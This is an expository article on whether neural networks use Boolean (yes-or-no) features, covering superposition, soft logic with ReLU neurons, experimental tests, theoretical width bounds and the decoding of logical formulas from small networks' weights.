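# Boolean features in large neural networks: the evidence for them and what recovering them would require

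## What it means for a network to use Boolean features

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the outputs are useful, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle should represent. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses in later computation. Some properties come in degrees, such as how positive a film review is. Others are yes-or-no, such as whether a piece of text is inside quotation marks. A Boolean feature is a yes-or-no feature that the network combines with others by logical rules such as AND and OR.

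Small networks can work this way. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (later retitled *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and recovered the formulas from the signs of the weights, where each logical feature had its own code across a set of neurons. They leave open to what extent production networks contain Boolean features and the codes for them, and say that even the looser kind of logic they describe does not account for all of a network's computation.

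### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. In most of what follows, the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer puts many neurons side by side. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) followed by y = W₂h + b₂, where W₁ holds the weights coming into the neurons and W₂ holds the weights going out.

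Most language models are transformers, which alternate MLP layers with attention layers that move information from one position in the text to another. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. A layer near the end can therefore read what a layer near the start wrote, mixed in with everything else.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that neurons in large language models rarely seem to stand for a single feature, and that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They instead think of a feature as a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two features' directions. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all the directions at right angles, so some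 overlap. This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Superposition does not require Boolean features, so evidence of it in a language model is not evidence that the model's features are Boolean. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in toy experiments where each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

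To find the directions, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand directions, of which some hundreds are active at a time. One of its autoencoders learns a threshold for each direction, sets any strength below that threshold to zero, and leaves strengths above it unchanged. Its output therefore shows both whether a direction is active and how strongly, and much of the dispute over Boolean features is about whether the strength matters. Sparse autoencoders are also imperfect, so their dictionaries may have properties that the network lacks.

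### Logic on real numbers

AND is true when both inputs are true, OR is true when at least one is, and XOR is true when exactly one is. Two inputs have four possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A common way to write a rule with more inputs is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of clauses that are each an AND of variables or their negations. XOR in this form is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

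A single ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND, provided its inputs really are 0 or 1:

| x | y | x + y − 1 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the same neuron receives inputs of 0.6 and 0.7, their sum is 1.3 and the output is 0.3, whereas exact AND can output only 0 or 1. AND would give 1 if every value above one half counted as true, and 0 if only values near 1 did. For inputs of 0.4 and 0.7, the neuron outputs 0.1 even though 0.4 is false under either rule, because the output depends only on the sum. When x is exactly 1, the output equals y for any y between 0 and 1, so the neuron acts as a gate that passes a graded number through.

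Adler and colleagues call this soft Boolean logic and write AND in the general form ReLU(x + y − b), where the threshold b is learned in training. Setting b to 1.5 gives 0 for the inputs 0.6 and 0.7, but it also reduces the output for two fully true inputs to 0.5. Setting b to 0 gives a rough OR. The output is positive whenever either input is, but it is 2 when both are fully true, so whatever uses the output must treat 1 and 2 alike for the rule to be OR. Yang and colleagues instead extend AND to real numbers with min(x, y). This matches the ReLU form with b = 1 on all four rows of the table, so checking those rows cannot distinguish the two, but for inputs 0.6 and 0.7 it gives 0.6 where the ReLU form gives 0.3.

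Interference is one reason values between 0 and 1 matter. Suppose a feature is absent, six others are active at full strength, and each of the six overlaps with its direction by 0.1. If the overlaps are all positive, the absent feature reads as 0.6. A more negative bias removes small false signals of this kind, as Elhage and colleagues point out, though it also weakens true ones. A network can then sharpen the remaining values with an approximate step function. Yang and colleagues build one from two ReLUs, ReLU(z)/ε − ReLU(z − ε)/ε, which is 0 for z below 0, 1 for z at or above ε, and rises linearly in between. With ε = 0.1, this function turns the output of 0.3 into 1, but it also turns the 0.1 that came from 0.4 and 0.7 into 1.

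A ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so the ramp never becomes a true jump, however small ε is. This means no such network does exact logic on every real-valued input. It is still an open question whether the values that occur in ordinary use fall outside the ramps.

### Three conditions and how to test them

The term "Boolean feature" combines three claims: the feature's values cluster at two levels, later layers respond only to whether the value crosses a threshold, and the network combines the feature with others by logical rules. One of these claims can be true of a feature when the others are false. In many arguments about whether networks are "really" Boolean, people seem to take evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

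To test whether a feature has two levels, an experimenter can record its value on many ordinary inputs and plot the distribution. Two narrow peaks with little between them would support the claim, while a smooth spread or a third peak would count against it. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this test for single neurons. It defines a neuron as Boolean if the neuron takes at most two distinct values across every possible combination of Boolean inputs. The values need not be 0 and 1, so a neuron that outputs only 0 and 3.7 passes.

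Ordinary ReLU neurons mostly fail the two-value test. Li and colleagues prove that a neuron with random weights (symmetric around zero) and no bias, reading B Boolean inputs, fails with probability at least 1 − (B + 2)/2^B, which is about 98.8 percent for ten inputs. They also trained small ReLU networks to fill in the truth tables of logical formulas. The networks got the entire table right for 98.7 to 99.9 percent of the formulas, but only about 10 percent of the neurons in the first hidden layer passed the test, and about 20 percent across all hidden layers. Allowing two tight clusters instead of two exact values barely changed the count. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the networks reason logically inside. That goes further than the result supports, because a two-level feature may lie along a direction that runs across many neurons, none of which is two-valued on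 its own. The result does show that correct logical answers do not guarantee Boolean neurons, even on a purely logical task.

A ReLU neuron that often outputs exactly zero represents a sparse feature, but that feature may not be two-valued. A neuron that is zero on 95 percent of inputs may output anything from 0.1 to 5 on the rest, and those differences may carry information that later layers use. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias and weights 1 and 2 on two Boolean inputs outputs 0 when both are false, 1 when only the first is true, 2 when only the second is true, and 3 when both are true.

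Whether a feature looks two-valued also depends on the inputs used to test it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero, so that people could trace the connections. One node is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. It looks two-valued on a test made only of quoted strings, but over the whole training data it has a third level, near zero, for text outside any string. Interference has the opposite effect of making a two-valued feature look less so, because it spreads two sharp levels into broad peaks. A wide peak is therefore weaker evidence than a third peak that a feature isn't two-valued.

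Testing the threshold claim requires changing the feature's strength while holding everything else fixed and observing the later layers. If the claim is true, they should change a great deal when the strength crosses the threshold and not at all when it varies on one side. A response that grows steadily with the strength is evidence against the claim. Gao and colleagues point out that knowing exactly when a feature is on does not explain what it does, because one must also explain why it was on to the degree it was, or show that the degree is irrelevant. They replaced the value at every node of a circuit with one of two fixed numbers, depending on which side of the midpoint it fell, and measured how much worse the model did. The model could still do many of the tasks, but some nodes could not be reduced to two values in this way, including one that takes three meaningful values and others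 whose values grow continuously through the text.

Weaker forms of evidence are easier to get. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that classifiers do well when they are told only which autoencoder features were on. But the experimenters trained those classifiers, and the network's own later layers may use the feature strengths that were left out. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), keeping only the pattern of active units lowered a sparse code's classification accuracy by less than 0.4 points, but in regression, where the answer is a quantity, it made results worse for every kind of activation. A more direct test is to put the on-or-off values back into the language model. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, using autoencoder-like networks they had trained with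 activations that could only be 0 or 1, and the model predicted text worse than it did with graded activations. They used binary activations to address a known concern that the exact strength of each autoencoder feature contains hidden, uninterpretable information.

Testing for logical combination requires varying two features together. The experimenter sets them to all four combinations of off and on, holds the rest of the network's state fixed, and records some later quantity f, such as the strength of a feature in a later layer. The experimenter then computes f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is zero if the two features add their effects. If f runs from 0 to 1, the result is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Of the sixteen two-input rules, only the six that ignore at least one input give zero. So if f depends on both features and the result is still zero, the network is adding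 them and not applying logic to them. A nonzero result is weaker evidence for logic, because multiplying two graded strengths also gives one, as does the soft AND with inputs of 0.6 and 0.7. Telling these cases apart requires measuring f at intermediate strengths as well as at the four combinations of off and on.

In practice, one of these claims can fail while another nearly holds. One circuit of Gao and colleagues determines how the model closes a Python list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and writes a number that grows with how deeply the lists are nested, so the number fails the test for two levels. A later attention head responds only when the number is large enough, which makes the reading of it close to a threshold. The grading still matters, because in a long list the average gets diluted and the model fails to close the list correctly. One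 can also imagine the opposite case, in which several features have strictly Boolean values but are combined as votes, each adding a fixed amount to the score of the same next word.

### Which networks count

Here, a production network is one trained on natural data for real use. A language model that people download and use is a production network, even if it is small. The formula-learning networks of Adler and colleagues are not, because they were built to study a known task. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues learned from realistic code, but they are not production networks either, because they were trained so that researchers could study their internals.

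All of the tests above require access to a network's activations, and most also require changing them, so outside researchers work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all published measurements come from such models with at most a few billion parameters (weights and biases). Quirke and colleagues used two versions of SmolLM2, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) includes results for Llama 3.2-1B, which has about one billion. The largest deployed models are far bigger, and these measurements can only suggest whether their features are more or less Boolean.

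## What theory says a network can compute with Boolean features

A layer that devotes one neuron to each logical feature can compute only as many features as it has neurons. A layer can compute far more if each neuron helps compute many features, provided the input features are Boolean and only a few are on at a time. Researchers call this computation in superposition. The theory consists of constructions, which are explicit methods for setting the weights, and lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters that any construction needs.

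### Computing every AND at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a single layer that takes m Boolean features, at most s of which are on for any input, and makes the AND of every pair available. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

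An AND is available, in their sense, if it has a read-off. A read-off is a fixed list of weights, one per neuron, such that the weighted sum of the activations is within ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. The definition requires this closeness because, if the sum only had to be higher when the AND is true than when it is false, the gap could be arbitrarily small. The next layer computes a continuous function, so it could not turn every such gap into a clear 0 or 1.

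Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1, and gives it a bias of −1. The neuron therefore outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are on. To read off A AND B, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. Suppose there are four such neurons, with the subsets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, B, F}:

| Features on | ABC | ABD | ABE | ABF | Average | A AND B |
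|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, C, D, E, F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When A and C are on, the neuron for {A, B, C} gives the same output as it would for A and B, which adds a quarter of a true signal to the average. Each further active feature can activate another neuron. With five features on, the read-off is 1 even though B is off, so the method works only when few features are on at once.

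The leak shrinks as the number of neurons grows. In a layer of 10,000 neurons where each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.1, features A and B share about 100 neurons, and a third feature, C, connects to about 10 of those. If A and C are on and B is off, the read-off for A AND B is therefore about 0.1. If C and D are on and both A and B are off, a false signal can come only from a neuron connected to all four features, and about one of the 100 is.

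None of these figures depends on m. The number of features still matters because the connections are random, so some pairs will share unusually few neurons, or will share unusually many of them with a third feature, and this becomes more likely as the number of pairs grows. The width needed to prevent this for every pair grows only as a power of log m. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed s, log⁸ m/ε² neurons are enough, up to a constant factor.

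For large enough m this is far fewer than one neuron per pair, but m may have to be very large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² brings this to 2.5 × 10¹², which is five times the number of pairs, so one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. This figure isn't a real estimate of the width, because the proof doesn't specify the constant, and natural logarithms would make the figure about nineteen times smaller. The proof also looks loose, since its separate error estimates seem to allow log⁴ m/ε², or about 16 million neurons in this example. Formulas like these describe how the number of neurons grows with m and are of very little use for predicting what a layer with a few thousand neurons can compute.

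Sharper results exist for narrower cases. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies one threshold layer that computes logical gates from features stored along random directions. For pairwise AND, its analysis of how many dimensions the layer needs agrees with exact simulations. Bringing the expected number of errors close to zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability, because a rare unlucky draw causes many errors at once.

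### Random weights

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a network can have these read-offs before any training. Their result covers a one-layer ReLU network that receives m Boolean features, each on its own input coordinate, with at most s of them on at once. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and every bias is zero. If the layer has at least on the order of 1/ε² neurons, ignoring powers of log m, then with all but negligible probability every pairwise AND has a read-off with error below ε.

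The read-off for A AND B adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If only A is on, the two groups have the same average output, so the result averages zero. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other feature on, the same-sign neurons then average about 0.80 and the others about 0.33, and the difference is the signal. Other active features add noise, which has no systematic direction and shrinks as the layer gets wider.

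This makes it more plausible that trained networks contain such ANDs, as Hänni and colleagues suggest, but it also makes finding one much less informative. Someone who knows a random network's weights can read all of its ANDs, even though no later layer has learned to use them. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can detect a property that the network never uses.

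### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input coordinate. Inside a large network, the features would probably arrive in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats this as a separate difficulty from having few neurons to compute with. The layer can then recover each feature only approximately, and a neuron that takes many features as input adds up many small errors.

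For the all-pairs task with superposed inputs, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues gives a width of about √m/ε², again ignoring powers of log m. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this task, but the theorem with that width covers a different task, following a logical circuit through many layers. Later papers have quoted both figures for the all-pairs task. Shi and colleagues match the widths to the tasks as the theorems do.

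A layer even narrower than √m can do the all-pairs task. A corollary of the random-weight result shows that, for superposed inputs with exactly s features on, a layer of width d can make every pairwise AND readable with an error of about 1/√d. This holds for any m that is a fixed power of d, such as d³ or d¹⁰. The next result shows what this corollary leaves out.

### The cost of choosing which features to compute

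A useful layer has to compute particular features and pass them on. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) therefore consider an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs. They prove that such an architecture needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of neurons. Different lists of ANDs are different functions, so they require different parameter settings, and B bits of parameters allow only 2^B settings. The same m′ ANDs have m′! possible orders, so B must be at least log₂(m′!), or roughly m′ log₂ m′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. A layer of n neurons that reads n inputs has n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers n must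 be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

The counting argument doesn't depend on ReLUs or superposition, so it holds for any activation function. It also allows for some mistakes, because Adler and Shavit select lists that differ from one another on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. The list can therefore still be identified from a network that makes few enough errors.

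The bound is easy to meet at realistic sizes. For a million outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, one 1,075 × 1,075 weight matrix would hold them, and most language models have wider MLP layers than that. Much of this information specifies the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, the bound for error-free networks falls to about m′ log(m(m − 1)/(2m′)), which is close to m′ when the list includes a sizeable share of all pairs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results may overstate what is required for such tasks.

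A layer can store far more features than it can compute. If only a few are on at once, it can store m′ features in about log m′ dimensions, because n dimensions can hold exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. But n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n outputs in the sense of the theorem. Adler and Shavit note that before this bound, nothing ruled out computing exponentially many features.

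Hänni and colleagues seem to beat the bound, since they make all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs readable with far fewer than √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit comment that an earlier version of that work kept inputs and outputs out of superposition, which made the problem easier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adler and Shavit's bound applies either way. Shi and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't have to encode which pairs to compute. A later layer that picks out particular ANDs does have to encode which ones, and the weights it uses to do so are parameters too.

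Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly matches the bound, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Each input feature arrives as a code, a random set of neurons that are active when the feature is on. Averaging over the set recovers the feature, with a small error from overlapping sets.
2. Each AND on the list gets a random set of neurons of its own, called an output channel. The layer sends both of the AND's inputs to that set and applies a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so the neurons in it stay active only if both inputs are on.
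3. The network averages over each output channel to recover the AND, and writes the result in a fresh random code.
4. A few ReLUs turn values near 0 into exactly 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1.

Multiplying adjacent matrices together in advance means the network never needs a layer as wide as the full list of features. Hänni and colleagues' construction instead assigns random sets of neurons to the inputs and computes each AND with the neurons its two inputs share. Output channels are more efficient when each input takes part in few ANDs. For inputs that take part in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, Adler and Shavit switch to codes assigned to the inputs. Pairs of one input used in few ANDs and one used in many require an additional construction.

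For a million outputs, √m′ log₂ m′ is about 20,000, far less than 2.5 × 10¹⁰, but this version of the construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the required size by about v2^v log m, and v2^v alone is 10,240 for ten active inputs and about 10³² for a hundred. The autoencoder dictionaries described earlier suggest that hundreds of features are active at a time. If so, the construction offers no savings at any realistic size.

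### Why many layers require error correction

Small errors are tolerable in a single layer, because whoever reads its output can round 0.1 down to 0. But a second layer would receive the unrounded 0.1 as input. If x and y can each be off by 0.01, then x + y − 1 can be off by 0.02. If the error doubles at every layer, it reaches 1.28 after seven layers, which is more than the difference between true (1) and false (0).

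Superposition adds a worse problem, because active features leak small signals into inactive ones, and in the next layer those signals leak back as noise. Although few features are active on any input, the weights for all the inactive ones are still present and contribute to the noise. The noise first appears in the second layer of computation, so experiments on networks with only one such layer can miss it.

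A network can remove small errors with the approximate step function described earlier. If the ramp runs from 0.25 to 0.75, as in ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5), the function removes any error smaller than 0.25, whether the feature is off or on. This error correction suits Boolean features well because they have only two correct values.

Correcting errors in many superposed features with few neurons is harder. Hänni and colleagues construct a correction layer of width d that works for up to about d^(3/2) features. The exponent follows from a rough estimate. If there are m features and each uses about √d neurons, each neuron reads about m/√d features, with an error of about 1/√d per reading. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error on a neuron is about √(m/√d) × 1/√d, or √(m/d^(3/2)). This is small only when m is well below d^(3/2).

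A network of width d can simulate a Boolean circuit of width about d^(3/2) by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. This works through a very large number of layers, on all but a negligible fraction of permitted inputs. For a circuit of width m with s active features, the network needs about m^(2/3)s² neurons. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Even ignoring logarithmic factors, m^(2/3)s² is smaller than m only if m exceeds s⁶, which is a million for ten active features and a trillion for a hundred.

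The widths belong to the following tasks, with constants and the accuracy ε left out:

| Task | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
| All pairwise ANDs of m features, separate inputs | log⁸ m | Hänni and colleagues |
| All pairwise ANDs of m features, superposed inputs | √m, times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| A deep circuit of width m with at most s features on | m^(2/3)s², times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
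| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, two inputs on | √m′ log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
| The same, minimum for any method | √(m′ log m′) | Adler and Shavit |

Adler and Shavit's layers also chain to any depth, because each outputs exact zeros and ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes their higher capacity, nearly d² features compared with d^(3/2), to this thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness explains the difference, because any read-off with an error below one half also becomes exact once thresholded. The constructions differ in their tasks, how they route signals and which inputs they cover, so comparing exponents alone is risky.

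The theory predicts that if a trained network computes through many layers in superposition, its later layers will remove small disturbances. Small changes to an activation should then barely affect the output, producing a plateau, while larger ones should affect it abruptly. GPT-2 small, an early language model, shows such plateaus, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction.

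### Small circuits that are not Boolean

*Circuits in Superposition* (Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. In its construction, a large network contains many small ones, called circuits, only a few of which receive a nonzero input at a time. Several neurons of the large network represent each neuron of a circuit, and averaging over them recovers its value, much as averaging recovers an AND. The values inside a circuit can be graded and need not lie along single directions. Computing in superposition, like storing features in it, therefore does not require Boolean features.

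The original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, finding that a network with D neurons per layer can fit about D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d, ignoring logarithmic factors, when at most z circuits are active. So the number of circuits grows in proportion to the number of parameters, in line with Adler and Shavit's count for Boolean functions.

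This design also depends on noise suppression. Each circuit must not respond to small inputs while it is inactive, so that the neurons used only by inactive circuits stay at zero and block the noise. An active circuit may pass its errors on, as long as it does not amplify them. The theory therefore predicts a plateau, a region in which small disturbances to an inactive feature have no effect, for both Boolean and graded circuits, so finding one does not distinguish between them. Only Boolean features should also be insensitive to small changes while they are on.

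*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the design with hand-set weights. Each circuit used four neurons to repeatedly rotate a two-dimensional vector, which is a continuous operation. Rotations alone did not work, because a rotation turns a small false input into an equally small false output and never removes it. The paper therefore added a Boolean feature to each circuit as a switch, which lets the rotation through when it is on and blocks it when it is off. The step function described above cleans the switch at every layer. Other kinds of circuit might ignore small inputs without a separate switch, so the test does not prove that every such network needs one.

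The test also shows that practice can fall far short of the formulas. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold 250 four-neuron circuits if they share no neurons, while D²/d² would suggest 62,500. With 557 circuits, the average circuit beat the trivial guess for only the first three of five rotations. When three circuits were active at once, at least one failed on the first rotation. Once errors grew large enough to switch on neurons that should have been silent, those neurons let in more noise, which switched on still more.

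According to the discussion of the results, the error formulas hold when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits. At this size, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without superposition. If the same limit holds for wider networks, the advantage would appear only at larger sizes. A layer of 10,000 neurons, for example, could fit 25,000 such circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing. Better designs may improve on this. For the special case of exactly one active circuit, Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) gives a construction with no error.

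### Possibility, cost and training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may produce quite different ones. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts weights in small steps to reduce a network's error, and the result may compute only the most useful features. The theorems about Boolean circuits also assume Boolean inputs, so they cannot show that a trained network's features are Boolean. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that features with continuous values or more than two levels are common in real networks, and they acknowledge that their whole view of computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

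The lower bounds hold regardless of how the network is trained, but they limit what an architecture can be set to do across a family of tasks. Shi and colleagues point out that a single specialised function may have a much smaller implementation. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound gives only a maximum number of features for certain tasks and no reason to think that a trained network comes close to it.

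The random-weight theorem makes the constructions somewhat relevant to training, because training might only have to strengthen and use ANDs that are already readable. There is stronger evidence for output channels, which Adler and Shavit designed on paper, because Adler and colleagues later found the same pattern in small networks they had trained.

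## Reading Boolean formulas from the weights of small networks

The simplest network that Adler and colleagues decoded has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and one output. They trained it on an OR of eight clauses, each the AND of two variables. The training data contained inputs and correct answers but not the formula.

The first-layer weights form a 16 × 16 table, W₁, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The table looks like noise until one compares its columns. The variables x₃ and x₁₁ make up one of the clauses, and their columns follow a common pattern on the neurons {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}. This set of neurons is the clause's code, and every other clause has its own. Adler and colleagues call the neurons that carry a clause its feature channel, and the theory feature channel coding. Studying one neuron at a time reveals little because clauses share neurons.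 If every clause used six neurons, the average neuron would serve three clauses.

### How a code detects a clause

A hidden neuron is a positive witness if its weight to the output is positive and a negative witness if that weight is negative. A positive witness's activity counts as evidence that the formula is true. For x₃ AND x₁₁, a positive witness has positive weights from both variables and a negative bias, which makes it a soft AND. A negative witness for the same formula has a positive weight from one variable and a negative weight from the other, so it activates when the first is on without the second.

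When x₃ and x₁₁ are both on, their weights add up on the positive witnesses and cancel on the negative ones, so the output rises. If x₁₁ is off and a variable from another clause is on instead, the sum is as high as before on any positive witness that the two clauses share, and that neuron activates even though no clause is true. But the other clause has a different code, so on the remaining positive witnesses x₃ is alone and stays below the threshold. x₃ also activates negative witnesses, because x₁₁ no longer cancels it there.

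A smaller network with round weights shows the arithmetic. It computes (A AND B) OR (C AND D) with three positive and two negative witnesses:

- P1 = ReLU(A + B + C + D − 1)
- P2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- P3 = ReLU(C + D − 1)
- N1 = ReLU(A − B + C − D)
- N2 = ReLU(−A + B − C + D)

The output is P1 + P2 + P3 − N1 − N2, and the formula counts as true if this exceeds 1.5.

| Variables on | P1 | P2 | P3 | N1 | N2 | Output | Formula |
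|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | true |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | false |
| A, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | false |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | false |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | true |

P1 gives the same value for A and B as for A and D. Only P2, which belongs to only one of the two clauses' codes, distinguishes the two cases.

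The positive witnesses would be enough here, because a false input activates at most one of them. They are no longer enough with a third clause. If there is one positive witness for each pair of clauses, a single true clause activates two witnesses, while a false input with three unpaired variables, one from each clause, activates all three. The network therefore needs the negative witnesses to count the unpaired variables against the formula.

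Only P2 and P3 are two-valued neurons in the sense of Li and colleagues. P1 takes four values and the negative witnesses take three each, yet the network computes the formula correctly on all sixteen inputs. Codes like these, with more than two values per neuron, may be one reason so few neurons passed the two-value test.

### Recovering the pairs

To recover the clauses from W₁, Adler and colleagues match columns:

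1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. For each input, compute the correlation between its column and every other column.
3. Pair the input with the one whose column correlates with its own most strongly.

Absolute values are needed because the two variables of a clause have opposite signs on the negative witnesses. In the five-neuron example, A's weights are 1, 1, 0, 1, −1 and B's are 1, 1, 0, −1, 1. Their correlation is −0.25, while A's correlation with C is 0.69, so matching the signed columns would pair A with the wrong variable. With absolute values, A's correlation is 1 with B and −0.25 with C.

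Sixteen variables can be split into eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways, so a method that finds the right pairs is clearly not succeeding by luck. The codes also tolerate a good deal of noise, because two random sets of six neurons out of sixteen share 2.25 neurons on average, while two variables with the same code share all six.

Column matching relies on each variable belonging to only one clause. If A appears in both A AND B and A AND E, its column contains two codes, but the method can return only one partner for A. The method also needs enough neurons for training to produce distinct codes, and the columns of W₁ must correspond to the variables.

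The matching also doesn't show which rule connects the two variables. The neuron ReLU(A − B) computes A AND NOT B exactly. With a negative output weight, it is a negative witness for A AND B, but two such neurons with positive output weights, ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), compute XOR. The columns match equally well in either case, so telling the rules apart requires checking the signs of the first-layer weights, the biases and the output weights.

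### When the inputs arrive mixed

A layer inside a larger network doesn't receive one variable per input coordinate. Adler and colleagues imitate this with an embedding matrix C₀ that mixes the variables, so the hidden layer receives x′ = C₀x and its neurons compute W₁x′ + b₁. Since W₁x′ = W₁C₀x, the product W₁C₀ gives the weight of each original variable on each neuron. If the codes exist, they should appear in this product.

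One of the embeddings is a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. With four variables, it can produce these mixed inputs:

- x′₁ = A + B + C + D
- x′₂ = A − B + C − D
- x′₃ = A + B − C − D
- x′₄ = A − B − C + D

A neuron that needs A + B can get it as half of x′₁ plus half of x′₃. Four neurons that read the sums and differences for the clauses A AND B and C AND D then have these weights:

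| Quantity the neuron reads | Weights in W₁, on x′₁ to x′₄ | Weights in W₁C₀, on A to D |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| A − B | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| C + D | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| C − D | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |

Matching the columns of W₁C₀ pairs A with B and C with D. The same procedure applied to W₁ would pair x′₁ with x′₃ and x′₂ with x′₄. Those correlations are perfect, but the pairs are meaningless because each mixed input contains all four variables. The signs in W₁ are also misleading, because the neuron for A − B has two positive weights and the one for C + D has weights of opposite sign.

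The method doesn't depend on the special form of a Hadamard matrix. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, a study of pruning (removing weights from a network), Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found codes in W₁C₀ whether the embeddings were Hadamard, random, or learned along with the network's other weights. If C₀ has an inverse, training can reach any pattern of weights C₁ that the task calls for by setting W₁ to C₁C₀⁻¹.

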